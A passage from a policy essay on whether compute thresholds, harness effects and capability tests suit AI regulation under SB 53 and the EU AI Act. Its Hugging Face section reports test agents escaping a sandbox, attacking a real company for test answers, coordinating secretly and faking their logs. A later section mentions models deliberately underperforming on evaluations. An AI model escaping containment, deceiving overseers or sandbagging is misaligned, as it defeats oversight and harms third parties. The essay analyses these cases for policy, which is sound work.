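| 95% | 80% | 36% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 90% | 99% |

This helps explain why other studies appear to disagree. *Beyond the Model* (2026) concludes that weaker models gain more from elaborate harnesses. The OpenHands harness beat the simple mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve about half of the tasks with the simple harness, so the comparison leaves out really weak models. Starace found the largest effect in a very capable model, on questions hard enough to leave it room to improve. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of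 ten models in which more capable models gained less on software repairs but more on more open-ended programming.

The effect of a harness also depends on the kind of help it gives. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviewed the first copy's steps and could replace them. Compared with an automatically designed harness without a reviewer, this setup scored 1 point higher with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scored 12 points lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because the reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it checked and often made them worse. Lewis's improvements, which helped the same Qwen model, were fixed rules that did not depend on its judgement. A weak model may therefore gain more from a harness that settles some decisions in advance than from one that gives it more decisions to make.

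A model's ability to use a harness also depends on more than training compute. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters at a time, while Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion, so Qwen3-32B would take about one and a half times as much compute to train on the same amount of text. Yet it gained less than a quarter as much from the harness. Qwen3-235B also appears to be below the European threshold, since it would need about 76 trillion training tokens to reach it, roughly twice the number in the Commission's example. A compute threshold would not reliably separate models that can use a good harness from those that cannot.

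### The British warning of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attackers who use AI agents. The NCSC had seen more such attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency blamed the rise on widely available automated hacking tools, originally built for authorised security testing, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

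The NCSC also judged that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were "new or novel", and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The change was in the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks. If a known method works against one organisation in 500, an agent that tries it on 10,000 will get into about 20.

The warning comes closest to being evidence from real attacks that cheap models become more harmful when attackers connect them to good tools. It does not prove that compute thresholds missed these models, because Martin does not say how much compute was used to train them, and an attacker who buys resold access may be using a leading model that the laws cover. The NCSC also did not describe harm on the scale named in the New York and Illinois laws.

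The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published a week later on 1 December, concerns the progress of frontier models. The two warnings are compatible, because cheap models can make familiar attacks more common while new kinds of attack still depend on the most capable models.

### How far the comparison with robots holds

Software agents and robots both need less foresight because they can respond to the results of their actions. But software agents can have much larger controllers. Even Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small language model, uses about 300,000 times as many parameters for each token as the Delft racing drone's whole controller contains.

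McGeer put most of his effort into the walker's body, which left almost nothing for a controller to do. Many software agents instead have an elaborate controller, the model, and a very plain harness. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, with about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, while Claude Code sends about 16,600. Yet Liu and Han found an average difference of 0.2 percentage points between the two harnesses across four models on a larger set of tasks. The plain harness is enough because the model already learned to program in training.

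Some harnesses are closer to the robots. Agentless, for example, fixes the order of the work in advance, so the model only has to complete each stage. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published results, GPT-4o solved 38.8% of a set of software repairs with Agentless but 23.2% with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its actions. The survey lists scores between 73.2% and 77.6% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in three harnesses that also let the model choose.

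Agentless helped GPT-4o as Herbert's designers helped Herbert, by removing decisions that the controller would have made badly. Someone who has already worked out the steps of an attack could do the same for a model trained with little compute. In an unfamiliar network, the model has to choose the steps itself, and AISI's simulated attack suggests that a better model then matters more than a larger token budget.

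## What the laws leave out and what other rules catch

An AI system can fall outside a compute threshold law because its developer used too little training compute, or because the law does not cover that kind of model at any amount of compute. Lowering the threshold brings a system in only if too little compute was the sole reason it was excluded.

### Which models the laws cover

California's SB 53 applies its threshold of 10^26 operations only to foundation models. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The law does not cover a model that fails any of these conditions, and it gives no figure for how broad the data set or how wide the range of tasks must be.

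The California State Assembly's analysis records amendments that narrowed the bill by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the California Department of Technology now recommends changes to the definitions every year, but only the Legislature can make them. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the definition is simple to use and whether outsiders can check it. These criteria favour compute, because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, and outsiders may not have access to it afterwards.

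Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other systems. The Act's preamble adds that a model with at least a billion parameters should count if its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data from other parts. The European Commission's guidelines instead use the lower compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video.

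These indications conflict for both of the small language models described earlier from the Commission's annex. The 3.8-billion-parameter model is large enough but was trained with too little compute, while the 600-million-parameter model is too small but was trained with enough. Neither figure is decisive. Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

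### A drone, a robot and a language model

Three systems from earlier sections show how the definitions and the thresholds work together:

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | General enough for SB 53? | General enough for the EU rules? | Would a low enough threshold cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift's racing controller | At most 1.3 × 10^17 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 robot model | 5.8 × 10^23 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unclear |
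| 70-billion-parameter language model in a harness | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Swift's controller learned to fly around a race track, and flight commands are its only output. Even if California lowered its compute threshold to zero, the controller would still not be a foundation model.

GR00T-N1.5 is harder to classify. It builds on training with a broad range of images and text, and developers can adapt it to many tasks, so it probably meets two of California's conditions. But it outputs movements, and a court might decide that this does not meet the condition of generality of output. It exceeds the EU's figure of 10^23 FLOP, but it does not output language, images or video.

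The vision-language model inside GR00T-N1.5 may be a general-purpose model on its own, because it can generate text and its training accounts for most of the total compute. That does not necessarily give a robot company any duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Robot-specific training took about a sixth of GR00T-N1.5's total compute, or about a fifth of the compute used for the rest of its training. A company that adapted another developer's model in the same proportions would stay below the one-third limit.

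The language model clearly meets both definitions, and only its compute keeps it outside SB 53. In the EU, its provider has the basic duties for general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The heavier duties, which include testing for systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, normally begin at 10^25 FLOP. Adding a harness does not change the model's status under either law. A company that builds only the harness is not a "frontier developer" in California, because that term covers only those who have trained, or started to train, a frontier model.

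If both thresholds fell to 5 × 10^24, the laws would cover the language model but would almost certainly still miss the much smaller Qwen model that Lewis improved with a better harness.

### Designation below the European threshold

The Commission can place a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria it must consider, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's parameters, data and training compute, as well as its test results, its autonomy, the tools it has access to and the number of people and businesses using it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

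Annex XIII comes closer than any compute figure to accounting for coupling, because it includes tools and autonomy. The Commission could in principle designate the 70-billion-parameter model because of what it can do in a good harness.

But this power applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission could not use it for Swift. The Commission also has to find out which models deserve attention, whereas a compute threshold requires developers to come forward. Anyone can build a better harness for an open model later, so the relevant tools may not exist when the Commission first looks at it.

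### High-risk uses, machinery and drones

Another part of the EU AI Act regulates complete AI systems according to their use, whatever their training compute. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, and controlling the safety of water and electricity supplies. A small model that ranks job applicants can therefore be subject to more duties than a much larger one that writes advertisements. But the list describes work that organisations openly give to AI. A criminal's hacking agent is not on it, so the police would have to rely on ordinary laws against hacking.

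The Act as adopted in 2024 also treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need outside inspection, including some machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and the first major amendment to the Act came into force in August 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*.

Factory robots also come under machinery law. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of the whole machine, including foreseeable misuse. If a machine's safety functions use self-evolving machine learning, an outside body must check the machine. A robot could be exempt from this check if a learned model moved its arm but a conventional system stopped the arm whenever a person came near.

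The AI Act leaves most of the regulation of civil drones to aviation law. EU drone rules divide flights by risk. In the lowest-risk category, the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, remain in the pilot's sight, stay below 120 metres and drop nothing. That category also excludes flights in which the pilot cannot intervene, so a fully autonomous drone needs an authorisation to fly outdoors. The rules do not cover indoor flights, such as Swift's races.

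These rules suit small controllers better than a compute threshold does, because they apply to the whole machine in the place where it operates. But their main purpose is to prevent accidents. An inspector can verify that a robot arm stops before it hits a worker, and an aviation authority can keep drones away from airliners. The rules are less useful against deliberate attacks, because someone who plans to attack a crowd with drones will not apply for an authorisation.

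### Military uses

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company makes them. According to its preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. If a company sells the same drone to an army and a fire brigade, the Act can apply to the fire brigade's drone.

SB 53 has a narrower exception. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. So the small drones that the US Defense Department is buying would probably fall outside SB 53 even if their controllers were foundation models above the threshold. These exclusions matter a good deal because a large fleet of armed drones is one of the more plausible ways for small controllers to kill many people.

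### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what was publicly known that month. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. For the test, it had turned off the filters that its public products use to block high-risk hacking, and had confined the models to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without being instructed to.

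OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated with OpenAI's permission. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents were communicating, and 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

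The missing filters and shared messages may well have made the agents more dangerous. But the incident does not show how much of the attack depended on coupling, because there is no comparison with the same models in a different setting.

### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

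The word "threshold" has caused some confusion because it could refer to the amount of compute or the seriousness of an incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the same hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local took this to mean the level of threat that requires a report. But she may have meant compute, because a company can be above or below a compute threshold when a law passes, whereas a reporting threshold applies only after an incident.

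The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains the outcome without any reference to compute. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
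- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited, so only the clause about deception could apply. That clause excludes deception that a test was designed to bring out. Arnold and Llerena thought the hack arguably met this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They thought increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet.

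The later investigation strengthens the case for deception. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. But Snow spoke before that investigation was published, and its findings alone do not show that the hack raised the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The legal question therefore remains open, although the state has treated the incident as not reportable.

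Compute could have been a second obstacle if neither model exceeded 10^26 operations. Outsiders cannot rule this out without OpenAI's figures, but there are reasons to doubt it. Arnold and Llerena call both systems frontier models and do not mention the compute threshold as a problem. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, an explanation based on the incident rather than the model. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold, so Wiener presumably thinks the models exceeded it.

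The main obstacle therefore appears to be the definition of a reportable incident. That definition would have been an obstacle at any compute threshold, so the case is poor evidence that the threshold is too high.

SB 53 did apply in part. The law firm O'Melveny notes that it requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. But these assessments are no substitute for a report when something has gone wrong.

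Some people may have expected SB 53 to do more because a California State Senate press release said it would require reports of major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model, without mentioning that someone had to be hurt. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law aims to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. The present definition makes that harder because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the law requires a report only if an incident involved deception or increased risk, and a developer may be unable to tell whether it did until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or revealed a failure of safety measures.

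### The same incident under European law

In Europe, the disagreement is about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this made the Hugging Face incident reportable, though similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office.

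Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, takes the opposite view, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers are unsure how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company. The duty to report also begins only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible had never been released. As in California, lowering the compute threshold would not settle the matter.

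Data protection law avoids these problems because it depends on what happened to the data. HSF Kramer explains that under British and EU rules, a personal data breach can occur without a human attacker. The rules then apply whether the software responsible was a frontier model or a short script. But the duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, so it does not require the AI developer to explain how its model behaved.

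California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A lawsuit can lead to penalties or a change in behaviour, but only after the harm has happened.

### California's proposed changes

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, even though nobody was hurt.

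Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans in September, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it makes these recommendations:

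- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting companies write their own.
- Independent testers should examine models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

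Wider incident reporting and testing during development both address what went wrong in the Hugging Face case, and neither requires a lower compute threshold. The baseline standards could make a bigger difference to small models. If "all AI companies" includes firms that make drone controllers or harnesses, California would regulate developers that SB 53's definitions now exclude. But standards written for language models would make little sense for Swift, so the state would need to vary them by type of system.

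### The 10^25 proposal

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules would cover only those that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for severe risks, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The government could block the release of a dangerous model and impose penalties based on the developer's worldwide revenue.

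Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised a revision.

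David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected for the opposite reason. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

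Sacks developed the argument on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that rules meant for the most advanced systems would therefore also cover developers of much less capable ones, and would help established firms because large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small companies and independent developers. He had earlier accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

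Sacks is right that a company no longer has to be very large to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP with no other condition would cover such firms, and more of them as chips get cheaper.

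But Anthropic's proposal also sets financial limits, so a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt however much compute it used. Sacks may have meant "eventually" to refer to companies that grow past these limits, but a company that earns $500 million a year from AI is hardly small. His objection is stronger against the limit on research spending, because a start-up with several billion dollars from investors could exceed it before earning much. His figure of 10^27 also doesn't fit all leading models, since McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26.

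Because of the financial conditions that answer Sacks's objection, a small company could release a dangerous open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and have no duties under the proposal. The proposal would also cover none of the three systems in the table, which all took less than 10^25 FLOP. In its June document, Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

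## Triggers based on measured capability

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers safeguards or oversight once tests show a model has reached it. A small model that reaches that level faces the same rules as a large one, regardless of how much training either received. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory rules of this kind for the few companies at the frontier.

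Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do, and he gave the Hugging Face hack as a reason. According to IT之家, he said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. There is little public evidence that the threshold was the reason. The California official who explained why no report was needed referred to the incident itself, and McCandlish has said that Anthropic does not know how much compute its competitors use.

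### From a threat to a trigger

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what currently stops them. Suppose the threat is an attack with a known disease by someone who has a science degree but has never worked with dangerous organisms. This person could learn much of the theory from books but would probably get stuck in the laboratory. A model that helped them past that point would make an attack more likely, so the developer sets the threshold at that amount of help.

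Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people build a real weapon, so testers use substitutes. They may ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, or have experts grade a plan written with its help. In an uplift trial, one group of people uses the model and another has only the internet. The difference between the groups' results measures the model's contribution, just as testing Otto with and without his notebook would measure the notebook's.

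Testers also have to do elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A commercial model refuses many questions about weapons, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Testers use a version without the usual refusals, improve the instructions, connect tools and allow many attempts. Otherwise, a model may score low even though a criminal who kept trying for longer could get it to do the task.

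Finally, if the results are at or near the threshold, the developer introduces the safeguards it has planned for that level, such as filters on the model's answers and stronger protection against theft of its parameters.

### The biological threshold at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks containing a threshold for this threat. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

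| Company and version | Name of the threshold | Ability that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN-3 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN uplift 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

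OpenAI's definition compares the help a model gives with the help available from tools that existed in 2021. The fixed date matters because older AI models also give some help. If testers compared each new model only with the previous one, each increase could look small even if the total increase was large.

Models from all three companies came close enough to these thresholds in 2025 to trigger a response. The first was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in May. In one Anthropic trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and experts scored the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the stronger safeguards. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. Google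 DeepMind uses a lower "alert threshold" to give early warning, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift in August.

So a capability threshold can work in practice before anyone has proof of danger. But it depends heavily on the company's judgement, and companies can rewrite their own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that no longer committed it to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. The new policy relies more on published risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the 186-page August report, which disclosed a good deal that Anthropic was not obliged to reveal, some of it alarming. Earlier in the year, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he had accepted Anthropic's decision to release that model under the same level of safeguards as Opus 4, but he thought the decision process was breaking down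 and could not be relied on for Opus 5.

OpenAI's framework is firmer as written. According to Lehane, it requires the company to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot make safe enough. OpenAI still decides whether it can make a system safe enough.

### A score belongs to a setting

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold can include coupling in its definition. OpenAI applied its biological threshold to the whole of ChatGPT agent, a product that combined a model with a web browser and other tools. The highest hacking threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework describes what a "tool-augmented" model can do.

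Coupling also affects the tests. Every score comes from a particular model *m*, run in a harness *h*, in an environment *e*. The ability that matters for an attack is the highest score in any setting that an attacker could arrange:

D(m) = max S(m, h, e), over all available h and e

Testing a model with one harness in one environment gives one value of S. Apart from measurement error, that value cannot be higher than D(m), so it is a lower bound on what the model can do elsewhere. Testing in another setting can raise this bound but never reduce it.

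The choice of setting can also change which of two models looks more dangerous. In the invented example below, the scores are the percentage of hacking exercises each model completes. Model A took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and Model B took 6 × 10^24. In the guided harness, an expert has already fixed the order of the steps.

| Setting (invented scores) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 55% | 20% |
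| Command line | 62% | 50% |
| Guided harness | 66% | 74% |
| Average | 61% | 48% |
| Highest | 66% | 74% |

Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for models that score at least 60%. If the rule uses the score without tools, neither model triggers it. If it uses the average score, only Model A does, although Model B has the highest score in the table. A rule based on each model's highest score covers both. Every compute threshold in law would cover Model A and miss Model B.

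The average would be a reasonable choice for harm that ordinary users cause by accident, if the regulator weighted each setting by how often people used it. It is a poor choice for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows that Model B works best in the guided harness will always use that harness.

Using the highest score creates two difficulties. The first is that measurement errors push it upwards. Suppose a model's true score is 55% in each of ten settings, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the ten will average about 63%, enough to trigger safeguards by chance. Testers can avoid this by rerunning the best setting and using only the new result.

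The other difficulty is deciding which settings count. If a human expert does most of the work in a harness, almost any model will score well. Running the same harness with a very weak model helps show how much the model contributes. If the weak model also scored about 70% in the guided harness, most of the danger would come from the harness, and restricting Model B would achieve very little. If the weak model scored 10%, Model B would be making a large difference.

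### METR's time horizons

A percentage score means little to someone who does not know the tasks. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation METR, proposed a more intuitive measure. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

The calculation fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is:

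p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

T is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If T is 27 hours and β is 1, chosen for simple arithmetic, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person a little under 7 hours. It also completes 10% of tasks that take a person 243 hours, if the curve still holds at that length. An attacker who can fail nine times unnoticed may therefore care more about the 10% figure, while a company that needs dependable software will care about the 80% figure.

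Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour on different tasks in March 2025. Most of the tasks involve software. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually did at least as well as the skilled people who attempted them. Models were also improving on work that is hard to score automatically.

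These abilities have become harder to measure as models have improved. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by February the best models could do nearly all of an expanded set. When two models complete almost every task, the test cannot show which is better. Longer tasks solve this problem but are expensive, since timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours means paying for 3,200 hours of work.

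Studies of people working with AI have run into a different problem. In METR's follow-up study comparing how long programmers took with and without AI tools, some programmers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to save them time and did not want to work without it. The study therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the results understated the benefit. Other programmers ran several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer had a clear meaning.

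METR has also studied how different harnesses affect time horizons. A 27-hour horizon applies to a model in METR's test setting, just as the percentages in the invented table apply to their own test settings.

### Late results and missing tests

Unlike a compute count, a capability test requires a trained model. Before the results arrive, the developer's staff may already be using the model, or someone may have stolen it. Agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face.

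Developers can reduce the delay by testing partly trained versions and by requiring tests before most of their own staff get access. Lehane describes a compulsory test of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, though it covered the model's behavior rather than its capability. Developers can also use compute as an initial filter to identify, before training, models that will need testing.

Another answer is to act at a lower level than the one that would be dangerous. If ability doubles every *h* months and the developer needs *m* months' warning, the warning level should be:

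alert level = dangerous level × 2^(−m/h)

Suppose, for illustration, that a time horizon of 100 hours would be dangerous and that new safeguards take six months to build. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the developer should start building them when the horizon reaches about 31 hours, which is not far above what public models can already do. An alert level meant to give three months' warning would be 56 hours. The formula assumes steady progress, so a sudden improvement in training or a much better harness could use up the margin in a few weeks.

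Tests can also miss uses that nobody has thought of. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that he does not know what new abilities the next generation of models will have, and that developers may not be testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Broad measures of ability give some protection, because an unexpectedly large rise in a general score is a reason to look for new dangers. A compute threshold offers similar protection before training, which is the best argument for keeping one alongside capability tests, even if the tests are good.

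A model may also deliberately underperform. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning during testing, which indicated that the model was unlikely to be doing this.

The result also depends on who does the testing and which tests they choose. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares the company's SWE-2 coding model with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The two models score almost the same on one coding benchmark, FrontierCode (50.0% and 50.9%), but on another, Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scores 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%. A rule based on FrontierCode would treat the models alike, while a rule based on Terminal-Bench 4 could require safeguards only for Fable 5.1. A developer who can choose the benchmark therefore has some control over whether the rule applies.

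Independent testers would help, but they need access to the models and freedom to publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers can see what kinds of evidence are missing, but they cannot check how the evidence led METR to its conclusions.

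A government that required such tests now would have trouble finding enough qualified people to run them. The Institute for Security and Technology examined OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and found that the proposal's most important requirements depend on things that do not exist yet, including agreed methods for testing severe risks and a system of certified assessors. The institute expects these to take several years to build.

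### Pretraining loss as a limit

In November 2026 Pachocki suggested a measure that falls between training compute and tested ability. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss, which he calls log-perplexity, and on other measurements. They would not train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone is replacing the present method of monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, compared with about 0.90 for GPT-4o.

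Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would not weaken as pretraining methods improve. If a developer finds a training method that needs only a tenth of the compute, the compute total falls tenfold but the loss stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considered loss a better basis for pacing than compute, though he was not sure it was exactly the right basis.

Losses are hard to compare across companies. Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI measured the loss of its 13 models on text from its own codebase, which other companies do not have. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, and the loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. The first has a loss of 0.90 and the second a loss of 0.69, which is inside the range that Pachocki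 associates with transformative abilities. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit.

This problem is fairly easy to solve. Dividing the total error by the number of characters gives both models the same result. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that an outside body could prepare a shared set of texts without much difficulty.

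Cheating is a more serious problem. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious version would also work. If such tokens make up 1% of the text and the model gives each a probability of one in a billion, each has a loss of 20.7, and together they add about 0.21 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then appear to have a loss of about 0.89, close to GPT-4o's.

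Auditors would probably notice missing Zs, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler tricks. They would want auditors to read the training programs and train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appeared, which is a form of elicitation. A developer who inflates the loss may give up almost nothing, unlike one who trains less to stay below a compute threshold.

### Kaplan's reply

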